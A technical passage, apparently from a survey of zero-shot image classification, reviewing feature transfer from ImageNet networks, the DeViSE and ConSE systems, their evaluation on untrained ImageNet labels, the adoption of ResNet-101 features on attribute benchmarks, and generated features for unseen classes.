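A network trained on B from start to finish classified 62.5% of the images correctly. Copying one or two layers from A made almost no difference, so edges, colour blobs and simple combinations of them appear to be useful whatever the classes are. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four to seven, and with seven it was down by about 8 percentage points. In the middle of the network, splitting the layers caused most of the loss, since the control's accuracy fell too. With six or seven copied layers, the control had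 almost recovered, and most of the loss came from features that had specialised in the A classes.

DeCAF's features came from layers 6 and 7, so the 8-point loss is a rough estimate of the effect of training the feature extractor on classes other than the ones being tested. The loss occurred even though the new output layer learned from over 1,000 labelled images per class. A zero-shot method has no such images to make up for poorly suited features, so its loss could well be larger, though the experiment doesn't measure it.

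The two groups were also very similar. For example, ImageNet-1K has 13 classes from the cat family, and a random division puts six or seven on each side. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second division, separating 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural things. The loss at the seventh layer grew to 25 points. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) notes that the study used very large and closely related sets of images, so its figures may not carry over to small datasets or very different kinds of images.

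Networks that started with layers copied from A, and then had all their layers trained on B, did 1.6 points better on average than networks trained on B alone. The benefit remained after 450,000 further training steps. Longer training does not explain it, because networks that started with layers from B trained for just as long without the same gain. Further training on other classes therefore does not necessarily erase the effect of the classes a network was first trained on.

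Researchers still compare layers in this way. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports results for linear classifiers fitted to early, middle and deep layers of current models and tested on pictures of textures. For most models, the deep layer gave the best results. The exception was iGPT, whose middle layer did best. The study describes iGPT as an autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct its input.

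### Do better ImageNet networks give better features?

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also supply better features. They used 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, and 12 other datasets. When they trained a logistic regression classifier on each network's last hidden layer, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the network's ImageNet accuracy was 0.99. It was 0.96 when they instead trained the whole network further on the new dataset, a procedure called fine-tuning.

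The near-perfect correlation held only when all the networks were trained with the same settings. Among the downloadable versions, it was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used dropout and other techniques that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but made the features much worse for other datasets. Together, these techniques had an effect about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Anyone choosing a public network by its ImageNet score could therefore easily have picked poor features.

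Cars and aircraft were a further exception. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network gave 93.3% accuracy on a set of 196 car models, compared with 92.7% for the same design trained from scratch. ImageNet-1K has more car photographs than that dataset (12,455 against 8,144), but they are divided into only 10 broad classes, such as "sports car". The small benefit suggests that a network's features depend on the distinctions in its labels as well as on the content of its training photographs.

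Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, examined this more directly. They measured how tightly a network's last hidden layer packs the images of each ImageNet class:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between the features of two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between the features of any two images. R² is 1 if all images of a class have identical features, and close to 0 if the classes are thoroughly mixed. One of their training methods has a temperature setting that controls how tightly the features of each class are packed together. They trained a 50-layer network at several temperatures and fitted linear classifiers to its frozen features. The table gives in brackets how many classes of each dataset match an ImageNet-1K class.

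| Temperature | R² | ImageNet | Cars (0 of 196) | Flowers (1 of 102) | Pets (25 of 37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0% | 58.5% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% | 89.3% |

Packing each class's features more tightly at first helped on ImageNet, but it ruined the features for cars and seriously damaged them for flowers. A classifier can't tell one car model from another if all sports cars have nearly the same features. The features for pets hardly got worse, and most of the cat and dog breeds in that dataset are ImageNet classes. Once each of its 1,000 labels had been matched to a breed, the ordinary ImageNet classifier could name 71.2% of the pets correctly without any new classifier being trained. The same method was correct for only 4.0% of cars and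 7.6% of flowers.

Kornblith and colleagues describe tightly packed features as "overfit" to the pretraining classes rather than to the training images. The pets are only one, easy dataset, but a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When they relearned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from about 40 new images each, tighter packing gave better results. This fits the argument from the linear output layer. Features can be excellent for the classes a network trained on and poor for others, so testing them on the trained classes is a bad way to predict how well they will work on new ones.

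The type of photograph also matters. All 12 datasets in the 2018 comparison came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to much newer ones, on six sets of images collected for practical purposes. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, ten more points of ImageNet accuracy were associated with a gain of half a point or less on four of the six: eye scans, skin lesions, cassava leaves and satellite pictures. The gain was about one point for animals in camera traps and three for proteins under a microscope. Nearly all the networks already scored above 98.5% on the satellite pictures, so that result means little. The eye-scan scores clearly could have improved, because extra training data and more varied copies of the images raised them where newer designs had not. The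 zero-shot attribute benchmarks consist largely of ordinary photographs, so the 2018 results are probably the better guide to them.

Linear classifiers on frozen features remain a standard test of image networks. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, fits a linear classifier to 50 training images from each ImageNet-1K class. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) used this kind of test to compare 46 newer models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plants, fungi and plankton. ImageNet accuracy explained only 34% of the variation in their average scores. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, ranking by ImageNet accuracy put a pair in the wrong order about 30% of the time. BioCLIP 2, trained on pictures of living things, averaged 41.7 on the ecology tasks, compared with 36.7 for the best version of CLIP, a general model trained on captioned web images, even though CLIP scored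 higher on ImageNet (83.9% to 80.0%).

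## 2013: Two systems extend the ImageNet classifier to 20,000 untrained labels

In 2013, three zero-shot systems used word vectors instead of attributes to describe their classes. Two, DeViSE and ConSE, came largely from researchers at Google. Both systems built on the 2012 ImageNet network and were tested on naming images from about 20,000 classes that the network had not been trained on. The earliest of the three was much smaller and didn't use ImageNet.

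### Word vectors and features learned without labels

Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. They trained on eight classes and kept two as unseen. An algorithm that uses no labels turned each photograph into a list x of 12,800 numbers. A matrix θ then mapped the list to a point in a 50-dimensional space of word vectors learned from Wikipedia. They chose θ to minimise the total squared distance between the training images and the word vectors w_y of their classes:

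J(θ) = Σ ‖w_y − θx‖²

To classify an image from an unseen class, the system picks the unseen class whose word vector is nearest.

The results depended on which two classes were unseen. With pairs such as cat and truck, accuracy reached about 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The system mapped cat pictures near "dog" and "horse", and it could place trucks because they resemble cars. It did badly when cat and dog were the unseen pair, because none of the other eight classes was similar enough for it to learn the difference.

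Socher and colleagues also wanted the system to handle seen and unseen classes together. They modelled each seen class as a bell-shaped cloud around its word vector. Images that fall inside a cloud go to an ordinary classifier for the eight seen classes, and the rest are assigned to the unseen class with the nearest word vector. The size of the clouds sets the balance between accuracy on seen classes and accuracy on unseen ones. When accuracy on seen classes was 70%, accuracy on unseen classes was between 15% and 30%, compared with 10% for guessing.

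In a further test, they added wrong answers to the list of unseen classes. Adding random nouns hardly affected accuracy, but adding close neighbours of the right answer, such as "kitten" and "rabbit" for cat, lowered it. This suggested that a test with thousands of labels would be difficult, since many of them would be close neighbours.

As with hand-designed features, there was no labelled pretraining that could overlap with the test classes. DeViSE and ConSE got much better features from labelled pretraining, which made such overlap possible.

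### DeViSE

DeViSE stands for "deep visual-semantic embedding". Frome and colleagues first trained a skip-gram model on 5.7 million Wikipedia documents containing 5.4 billion words. The vocabulary of about 155,000 terms included the names of ImageNet classes. A skip-gram model gives each term a vector and adjusts it to predict the terms that appear nearby, in this case within a window of 20 words. Frome and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. Among these vectors, the nearest neighbours of "tiger shark" were other sharks, such as "bull shark" and "blacktip shark".

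Separately, they trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet-1K and removed its output layer. The rest of the network turns an image into 4,096 numbers, v. A matrix M converts these into a list as long as a word vector, and the score of a label y is the dot product of that list with the label's word vector t_y:

score(x, y) = t_y · Mv

This is the compatibility score θ(x)ᵀWφ(y) in other symbols, with v as the image features and t_y as the class description. Frome and colleagues tried word vectors of several lengths and used vectors of 500 numbers in the zero-shot tests, so M had 500 × 4,096 = 2,048,000 weights.

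They trained M with a ranking loss, similar to the one Akata and colleagues used but with a margin of 0.1 instead of 1. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is

loss = Σⱼ max(0, 0.1 − t_y · Mv + tⱼ · Mv)

summed over the wrong labels j. A wrong label adds nothing to the loss if its score is at least 0.1 below that of the correct label. Suppose an image of a tiger shark scores 0.50 for "tiger shark", 0.45 for "bull shark" and 0.10 for "sports car". "Bull shark" is too close and adds 0.1 − 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.05. For "sports car" the sum is −0.30, which counts as zero. Training therefore concentrates on labels that the system might confuse with the right one. As in the earlier method, the algorithm drew wrong labels at random and stopped at the first one that broke the margin. The wrong labels were always labels of trained classes, which matters for the bias described below.

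At first they trained only M and kept the network frozen. Later they also trained the network's weights with the same loss, which typically added 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. All the training images came from ImageNet-1K.

On the 1,000 trained classes, DeViSE did almost as well as the original network, with a hit@1 of 53.2% against 55.6%. A control version with random vectors in place of word vectors reached 52.4%, so the meanings of the words contributed very little there. Those meanings are essential for an unseen class, because a random vector for "bull shark" would carry no information about its similarity to a tiger shark.

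### Why squared error did worse

Frome and colleagues also tried the squared error that Socher and colleagues had used, and got about half the accuracy. In their reply to reviewers, they argued that squared error is the wrong objective because the system outputs a ranked list of labels, and squared error measures only the distance to the correct label, ignoring wrong labels that may be closer.

An example with invented two-number vectors shows the difference. The correct label is at (1, 0) and a wrong label is at (0.8, 0.6). Two images, A and B, land at different points:

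| | Position | Squared distance to correct label | Score of correct label | Score of wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (1, 0.4) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Image B | (1, −0.4) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The system misclassifies A and classifies B correctly, but the squared error is 0.16 for both. The ranking loss is 0.1 − 1.00 + 1.04 = 0.14 for A and zero for B, so training moves A away from the wrong label and does not move B.

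This explanation is plausible, particularly because some class names, such as those of shark species, have very similar vectors, so a small error in the wrong direction can change the answer. However, Frome and colleagues reported only the overall drop in accuracy and did not test the explanation separately.

### ConSE

Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) proposed a simpler system, ConSE, in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*. Six of the seven people who developed DeViSE also worked on ConSE. It uses the same word vectors and kind of network as DeViSE, but keeps the network's output layer and needs no further training.

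The network first assigns an image x a probability for each of its 1,000 trained classes. ConSE takes the T most probable classes, y₁ to y_T, and averages their word vectors s(y), weighted by probability:

f(x) = (1/Z) Σₜ p(yₜ | x) s(yₜ)

where Z is the sum of the T probabilities. It then ranks the untrained labels by the cosine of the angle between their word vectors and f(x), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

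Norouzi and colleagues give the example of an image that the network judges to be a lion with probability 0.6 and a tiger with probability 0.4. The result is f(x) = 0.6 s(lion) + 0.4 s(tiger), a point between the word vectors of the two animals. The word vector of "liger", a cross between a lion and a tiger, is probably also near the midpoint, so "liger" is a likely answer even though the network never trained on that label.

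For example, suppose that s(lion) is (1, 0), s(tiger) is (0, 1) and s(liger) is (0.71, 0.71). (Real vectors for lion and tiger would be much closer together.) Then f(x) is (0.6, 0.4). Its cosine is 0.98 with "liger", 0.83 with "lion" and 0.55 with "tiger", so the predicted label is "liger".

The method relies on the network spreading its probability across labels related to the correct one. If the network had given "lion" a probability of 0.95 and "tiger" 0.05, the cosine would be almost 1 with "lion" and only 0.74 with "liger".

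### The two-hop, three-hop and full tests

To test DeViSE, Frome and colleagues took images from the full ImageNet collection whose labels are not in ImageNet-1K. They grouped the labels by distance from the trained classes, counted in hops along the ImageNet hierarchy. One hop leads from a class to its parent or to one of its children. Two hops can reach a grandparent, a grandchild or a sibling. This gave three tests:

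- two hops: the 1,589 labels within two hops of a trained class
- three hops: the 7,860 labels within three hops
- full: all 20,841 labels outside ImageNet-1K

The three-hop set contains the two-hop set, and the full set contains both, as Changpinyo, Chao and colleagues point out in *Synthesized Classifiers for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016). Their class counts are slightly lower (1,509, 7,678 and 20,345) because they had no word vectors for some class names.

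Norouzi and colleagues repeated the tests with ConSE. The table gives its results for T = 10, the best of the three settings they tried. In the rows marked "+ trained", the 1,000 trained labels were also possible answers, but all the test images came from untrained classes.

| Possible answers | DeViSE hit@1 | ConSE hit@1 | DeViSE hit@5 | ConSE hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 6.0% | 9.4% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
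| Two hops + trained | 0.8% | 0.3% | 7.9% | 17.0% |
| Three hops | 1.7% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Three hops + trained | 0.5% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Full | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Full + trained | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

With only untrained labels as possible answers, both systems did far better than chance. Random guessing among 1,589 labels gives a hit@1 of 0.06%, so DeViSE's 6.0% is about 95 times chance. On the full test, its 0.8% is about 167 times chance. These scores were still very low for practical use, and ConSE's first guess was wrong for more than 98% of the images in the full test. Later methods, including that of Changpinyo and colleagues, raised the scores somewhat on the same test.

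ConSE, which required no additional training, beat DeViSE at every k when only untrained labels were allowed. On the 1,000 trained classes, DeViSE was better at every k above 1, with a hit@10 of 83.3% compared with 71.6% for ConSE. Norouzi and colleagues concluded that DeViSE had learned a complicated mapping that overfit the word vectors of the trained labels and generalized poorly to new ones. Kornblith and colleagues later reported a similar problem, finding that features can overfit to the pretraining classes. But the cause of DeViSE's weaker results remains uncertain, because the two systems differ in several ways and no published result isolates how fine-tuning DeViSE's network affected its performance on untrained labels.

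With T = 1, f(x) is the word vector of the most probable trained class, so ConSE amounts to a lookup table from each trained class to a ranked list of untrained labels. It can produce at most 1,000 different first guesses, so nearly 20,000 labels in the full test can never come first. Its hit@1 was still 9.3% on the two-hop test and 1.3% on the full test, almost the same as with T = 10. Blends such as lion and tiger therefore contributed very little to the first guess. Most of the accuracy came from finding the most similar trained class and then the untrained label with the most similar name.

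Word vectors also caused errors. For a photograph of a spacecraft, DeViSE's top five labels included two meanings of "searcher" ("searcher beetle" and "seeker, searcher, quester") and two of "bongo" (the drum and the antelope *Tragelaphus eurycerus*), probably because a skip-gram model gives each word a single vector even if it has several meanings. The plain classifier's guesses for the same photograph, which included a warplane and a missile, were much closer.

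### Bias toward seen classes

On the two-hop test, DeViSE's hit@1 fell from 6.0% to 0.8% when the trained labels were added as possible answers. As with Mensink's method, the longer list explains only part of the fall. Going from 1,589 to 2,589 labels reduces the accuracy of random guessing by 39%, but DeViSE lost 87% of its accuracy and ConSE lost 97%. Both systems usually ranked a trained label first, which was always wrong for these images.

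The bias follows from how the systems work. DeViSE's loss rewards a high score for the correct trained label and compares that score only with the scores of other trained labels. If DeViSE is trained on tiger sharks and then given a picture of a similar shark whose label is untrained, the network will produce similar features, and M has learned to map such features towards the vector for "tiger shark". The vector for the untrained label may be close by, but M was never trained to map images to it.

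In ConSE, the bias follows from the formula. With T = 1, f(x) is the word vector of a trained class, so its cosine with that class is 1, the maximum, and no untrained label can score higher. The measured hit@1 was 0.2% rather than zero, probably because Norouzi and colleagues averaged the vectors of a class's synonyms to compute f(x) but ranked the synonyms individually. The average can then be closer to a word from another class. With T = 10, averaging across classes moves f(x) away from the trained labels, but only slightly when the network is confident.

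Norouzi and colleagues judged DeViSE slightly less biased toward trained labels because its hit@1 fell by less when those labels were allowed. At hit@5, however, DeViSE lost more than half its accuracy, falling from 18.1% to 7.9%, while ConSE lost less than a third, falling from 24.7% to 17.0%. With trained labels allowed, ConSE's hit@1 was 0.3% and its hit@2 was 6.2%. In many cases a trained label ranked first and the correct untrained label second, so the bias did less damage to the rest of the list.

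Accuracy also fell with three-hop labels. In their reply to reviewers, Frome and colleagues described a smaller experiment with 250 labels drawn at random from the three-hop set. Over two draws, hit@5 was between 31.5% and 35.7% with only those labels as candidates, and between 8.6% and 10.4% after they added the 1,000 trained labels.

None of these experiments is a full test of generalized zero-shot learning because, as Chao and colleagues note, the test images came only from untrained classes. A system could have done well by never choosing a trained label, which would make it useless in practice. Norouzi and colleagues suggested that separating trained from untrained classes required a better procedure than nearest-neighbour search. Researchers are still working on the problem. *CAST* (2026), which computes a classifier's weights for new classes from text, reports a systematic bias toward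 trained classes when the system compares all the scores together. It addresses this by scoring the two groups separately and choosing the group with the more confident top answer.

### Hierarchical precision

Hit@k treats all wrong answers alike. For a photograph of a telephoto lens, DeViSE's top prediction was "eyepiece", while the plain ImageNet classifier's was "typewriter keyboard". Frome and colleagues defined hierarchical precision at k, a measure that uses the ImageNet hierarchy to give credit for near misses.

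Hierarchical precision is the share of the system's top k guesses that belong to a set of labels counted as correct, averaged over the test images. For each image, the set starts with the true label. If it has fewer than k labels, the calculation adds every permitted label one hop away, then every permitted label two hops away, and continues outward until the set has at least k. If k is 5 and two of the five guesses are in the set, the image scores 2/5 = 0.4. At k = 1 the set contains only the true label, so the measure is the same as hit@1. *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) uses this definition and renames a different measure that had also been called hierarchical precision.

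The measure allows a comparison with the plain classifier, even though that classifier can return only trained labels and therefore has a hit@k of zero on untrained classes. The results on the two-hop test, with trained labels allowed, were as follows.

| k | Plain classifier | DeViSE | ConSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.181 | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| 10 | 0.174 | 0.201 | 0.260 |
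| 20 | 0.179 | 0.214 | 0.271 |

At k = 2 the plain classifier scored highest, although it cannot predict any of the test classes. Every test class is within two hops of a trained class, and classes that close tend to look alike. The classifier picks the trained classes that look most like the image, and these are often in the set of correct labels. Frome and colleagues took the result as evidence of how effective visual similarity alone can be at finding labels with a related meaning.

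The advantage disappears for larger k because the classifier has only a few labels close to the correct one. For a picture of a pineapple plant, it returned, in order, "pineapple", "coral fungus", "artichoke", "sea anemone" and "cardoon". DeViSE, which had many more labels available, returned "fruit", "pineapple", "pineapple plant", "sweet orange" and "sweet orange tree". On the three-hop test with trained labels allowed, both scored 0.053 at k = 2, and DeViSE scored higher from k = 5.

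Frome and colleagues reported that DeViSE's largest gain over the plain classifier was 82%. That figure corresponds to the three-hop test at k = 20, where DeViSE scored 0.236 with only untrained labels allowed and the classifier scored 0.130. Changing the permitted labels also changes which answers count as correct, so the comparison isn't quite fair. With trained labels allowed for both, DeViSE scored 0.214 and the gain was 65%.

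One reviewer of the paper by Frome and colleagues warned that hierarchical precision is also easy to misread. Hit@k requires only one correct guess among the k, whereas hierarchical precision is the fraction of the k guesses that fall in the right neighbourhood. If a system's 20 guesses always consisted of the true label and 19 unrelated ones, it would have a perfect hit@20 but a hierarchical precision of only 0.05. Conversely, a system could achieve high hierarchical precision by labelling blue sharks as other kinds of shark, without having learned to recognise a blue shark.

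### No exact class overlap

In the ImageNet test, the seen classes are the network's training classes, so no test class exactly matches a training class if the network was trained only on ImageNet-1K. The winning 2012 entry also included two networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. If either had been used, nearly every test class would have been a pretraining class.

The comparison with Mensink's method used 200 unseen classes from the 2010 challenge. A network trained on ImageNet-1K might already have learned some of them from labelled images, so Frome and colleagues told their reviewers that they would have to retrain on Mensink's division of the classes. The published comparison used only the 800 seen classes for training.

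The protection rules out identical classes but not very similar ones. For instance, the pineapple plant counted as unseen even though the network had trained on a class called "pineapple, ananas". Critics later questioned how much the two-hop test measures beyond this kind of resemblance.

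## 2014 to 2017: ImageNet features become the default on the attribute benchmarks

ImageNet features replaced hand-designed ones on AwA, CUB and the other attribute benchmarks between about 2014 and 2017. Several groups ran the same zero-shot method on both kinds of features, so their results can show how much of the progress in those years came from the features.

### The same methods with different features

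In *Transductive Multi-view Zero-Shot Learning* (2015), Fu, Hospedales and colleagues ran Direct Attribute Prediction on the ten unseen animal classes of AwA. It classified 38.4% of the images correctly with the dataset's six hand-designed features, 51.0% with OverFeat features, and 57.1% with OverFeat and DeCAF features together. On the 50 unseen bird species of CUB, where guessing gives 2%, it scored 9.1% with Fisher vectors and 26.2% with OverFeat.

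Akata, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, made a similar comparison with Structured Joint Embedding, which uses the compatibility score θ(x)ᵀWφ(y). Like the method described earlier, it learns W by ranking, but it corrects against the highest-scoring wrong class instead of one drawn at random. They compressed their Fisher vectors to 4,096 numbers, the length of AlexNet's features, so that length would not explain any difference between the two.

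Changpinyo and colleagues tested many methods, including their own, SynC. SynC builds a classifier for an unseen class as a weighted combination of learned base classifiers, with weights determined by the class's attributes.

| Method | Tested by | Features | AwA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | Fu and colleagues | hand-designed | 38.4% | 9.1% |
| | | OverFeat | 51.0% | 26.2% |
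| Structured Joint Embedding | Akata and colleagues | Fisher vectors | 42.3% | 19.0% |
| | | AlexNet | 61.9% | 40.3% |
| | | GoogLeNet | 66.7% | 50.1% |
| Direct Attribute Prediction | Changpinyo and colleagues | hand-designed | 41.4% | 28.3% |
| | | AlexNet | 50.0% | 34.8% |
| | | GoogLeNet | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| SynC | Changpinyo and colleagues | hand-designed | 42.6% | 35.0% |
| | | AlexNet | 64.0% | 46.6% |
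| | | GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 53.4% |

The near-tripling on CUB in the first test partly reflects a weak baseline. The same method reached 28.3% with other hand-designed features and different divisions of the classes. In the second test, compression also lowered the accuracy of the Fisher vectors. The ranking method from *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, usually called ALE (Attribute Label Embedding), used Fisher vectors of about 64,000 numbers and reached 48.5% on AwA and 26.9% on CUB. Structured Joint Embedding with GoogLeNet features of only 1,024 numbers still scored 18 and 23 points higher.

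Better features also increased the differences between methods. On AwA, SynC was 1.2 points ahead of Direct Attribute Prediction with hand-designed features and 9.2 points ahead with GoogLeNet. Graded class descriptions helped more with better features too. In tests by Akata and colleagues, replacing yes-or-no attributes with graded ones added 5.7 points on AwA with Fisher vectors and 14.7 with GoogLeNet. A likely reason is that a graded description ("whales are much bigger than monkeys") helps only if the features allow a graded prediction. The progress of these years therefore can't be divided neatly between features and methods.

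Good image features could make up for poorer class descriptions. On CUB, Structured Joint Embedding scored 28.4% with GoogLeNet features and word vectors from Wikipedia, slightly more than ALE had scored with Fisher vectors and human-made attributes.

ESZSL, a method that learns W by minimising a squared error, was an odd exception. Its accuracy on CUB fell from 38.3% to 34.5% when Changpinyo and colleagues switched from hand-designed features to GoogLeNet features. The features probably did not cause the drop, since *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) reports 54.7% for ESZSL on CUB, also with GoogLeNet features. This 20-point difference between two implementations of the same method is as large as most of the differences between features.

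Fu and colleagues also found that OverFeat features worked better than DeCAF features on AwA, although both networks follow AlexNet's design. They suggested that OverFeat's training data, from the 2013 ImageNet challenge, contained more animal classes. This is probably wrong, because the 2012 and 2013 classification contests used the same 1,000 classes. They also saw pretraining on more animals only as an advantage, but in a zero-shot test it is also a reason to check whether those animals include the test classes.

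### From DeCAF to ResNet-101

Four networks supplied most of the features on these benchmarks.

| Network | Numbers per image | Layer | Main reason for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCAF (AlexNet) | 4,096 | a hidden layer near the top | much better than hand-designed features, and free to download |
| VGG-19 | 4,096 | last hidden layer | better on AwA, with ready-made features for that dataset |
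| GoogLeNet | 1,024 | final pooling layer | more accurate than AlexNet at a quarter of the length |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | final pooling layer | usually more accurate than GoogLeNet, with ready-made features for all the benchmarks |

VGG-19 has a similar design to AlexNet but is deeper, with 19 layers of weights, and uses small 3 × 3 filters throughout. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, omits AlexNet's large hidden layers. Its last convolutional stage produces 1,024 maps, and the network averages each map into a single number, so its feature vector is only 1,024 numbers long. ResNet-101 does the same with 2,048 maps. It also adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers, making it possible to train networks of a hundred layers or more.

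Networks further down the table do not always give higher zero-shot accuracy. Changpinyo and colleagues noted that VGG features gave better results than GoogLeNet features on AwA but worse results on CUB. *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* (2016) therefore used different features for each dataset. When it modelled every class as a bell-shaped cluster, VGG features gave 84.6% accuracy on AwA and GoogLeNet features gave 81.4%. On CUB, GoogLeNet features alone gave 67.5%. Joining GoogLeNet's 1,024 numbers to ResNet's 2,048 raised accuracy to 73.8%, but joining them to VGG's output instead lowered it to 60.4%.

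Xian and colleagues chose ResNet-101 for their large comparison of methods because it performed better than GoogLeNet, though this was true of most methods rather than all. On the standard split of AwA, *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* lists Structured Joint Embedding at 66.3% with GoogLeNet and 76.7% with ResNet, while Direct Attribute Prediction fell from 60.5% to 57.1% and Indirect Attribute Prediction from 57.2% to 48.1%. Different groups produced the two sets of figures, so their implementations may account for some of the changes. *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (2017) found that VGG features were still about 2% better than ResNet-101 features on AwA, so accuracy alone does not explain why almost everyone settled on ResNet-101.

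### Feature files in place of photographs

ImageNet features became the default largely because of how researchers shared the datasets. A method with a frozen extractor needs only θ(x), so a file with one row of numbers per image is enough to train and test it. Most researchers had no other option for AwA1, because its photographs were unlicensed. Xian and colleagues list SIFT, DeCAF and VGG-19 among the features available for it. Researchers with only these files could not crop the images or fine-tune the network.

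Researchers also came to share features for datasets whose photographs were available, since a new method was easier to compare with older ones if it used the same features. *Structure propagation for zero-shot learning* (2017) used another group's GoogLeNet features for this reason. The paper on conditional variational autoencoders used VGG features for AwA1 because they came with the dataset. For fair comparison with earlier work, it used ResNet-101 features for AwA2, CUB and SUN, and AlexNet features for ImageNet.

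AwA2 removed the restriction on sharing photographs. Xian and colleagues collected its images from Flickr, Wikipedia and other public sources, and made sure that none of them appeared in AwA1. They released the images along with a 2,048-dimensional ResNet-101 feature vector for each. At four bytes per value, the features take up about 306 megabytes, so anyone could test a method on an ordinary computer without running the network.

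AwA2 is useful as a replacement for AwA1 only if results on the two datasets are comparable. They share the same classes and attributes, so a method can be trained on one and tested on the other. Xian and colleagues did this with 12 methods, using their proposed split. Changing the test images never changed a method's accuracy by more than 2.3 points, which suggests that the two sets of images are about equally hard to classify. Changing the training images sometimes had a larger effect. SynC scored 54.0% and 53.7% on the two test sets after training on AwA1, but 46.9% and 46.6% after training on AwA2.

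AwA2 let researchers try new feature extractors, but most used the features that came with it. *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) again uses 2,048-dimensional features from ResNet-101. *Two-Level Adversarial Visual-Semantic Coupling for Generalized Zero-shot Learning* (2020) still uses ResNet-101 without fine-tuning for fair comparison, although much newer networks existed by then.

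### Generating features for unseen classes

Once each class was represented by a set of 2,048-number feature vectors, researchers could try to generate such vectors without photographs of that class. *Generating Visual Representations for Zero-Shot Classification* (2017) did this with VGG-19 and GoogLeNet features, and training took about ten minutes on one graphics card. *Feature Generating Networks for Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) introduced f-CLSWGAN, the best-known method of this kind, which uses ResNet-101 features.

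It has two small networks. The generator G takes a class description c and a list of random numbers z, and outputs 2,048 numbers, x̃ = G(z, c). The random numbers provide variety, so that one description yields many different points, just as photographs of one species differ. The other network, D, takes a list of features and a description and returns a score. Training uses only the seen classes and has the objective

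min over G, max over D:  E[D(x, c)] − E[D(x̃, c)] − λP + βL

where E stands for an average and x for the ResNet features of a real photograph. D's weights change to give real features higher scores than generated ones, and G's weights change to raise the scores of generated ones. The penalty P stops D's score from changing too steeply between real and generated points. With that limit in place, the gap between the two average scores approximates the distance between the real and the generated clouds.

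The last term keeps the generated points useful for classification. Xian and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on real features of the seen classes. L is the average of −log P(y | x̃), where P(y | x̃) is the probability that this classifier assigns to the intended class, so L is lower when the classifier gives that class a higher probability for G's output. They set λ to 10 and β to 0.01.

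After training, G receives the descriptions of the unseen classes and generates as many feature vectors as needed for each. An ordinary classifier then trains on real features of the seen classes and generated features of the unseen ones. The table compares this method with ALE in generalized zero-shot learning on the proposed split.

| Benchmark | ALE: unseen | ALE: seen | ALE: H | Generated features: unseen | Generated features: seen | Generated features: H |
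|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 23.7% | 62.8% | 34.4% | 43.7% | 57.7% | 49.7% |
| SUN | 21.8% | 33.1% | 26.3% | 42.6% | 36.6% | 39.4% |
| AwA1 | 16.8% | 76.1% | 27.5% | 57.9% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

These large gains combine two effects: better recognition of unseen classes and less bias toward seen ones. ALE had no correction for this bias, whereas the new classifier trained on examples of both seen and unseen classes. When only unseen classes were possible answers, so the bias could not affect the results, the same classifier beat ALE by 8.3 points on AwA1 (68.2% against 59.9%), 2.7 on SUN and 2.4 on CUB. Much of the improvement in H therefore seems to come from a better balance between seen and unseen classes. Subtracting a constant from the seen classes' scores, as Chao and colleagues did, also changes that balance, without a generator.

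Generating whole photographs worked less well than generating features. Xian and colleagues used StackGAN, a network that draws 256 × 256 pictures from sentences, to illustrate the unseen birds, and then ran the pictures through ResNet. On CUB, H was 31.9% with these pictures, 45.1% for ALE with sentence descriptions and no generated data, and 54.0% with generated features. Many of the pictures looked like birds but lacked the details that distinguish one species from another. Each picture also has 196,608 values to generate, compared with 2,048 for a feature vector. ResNet has already discarded most of what varies between photographs of one class, so a generator with a single hidden layer is enough to produce features. *Multi-modal Cycle-consistent Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018), which extends f-CLSWGAN, generates features for the same reason.

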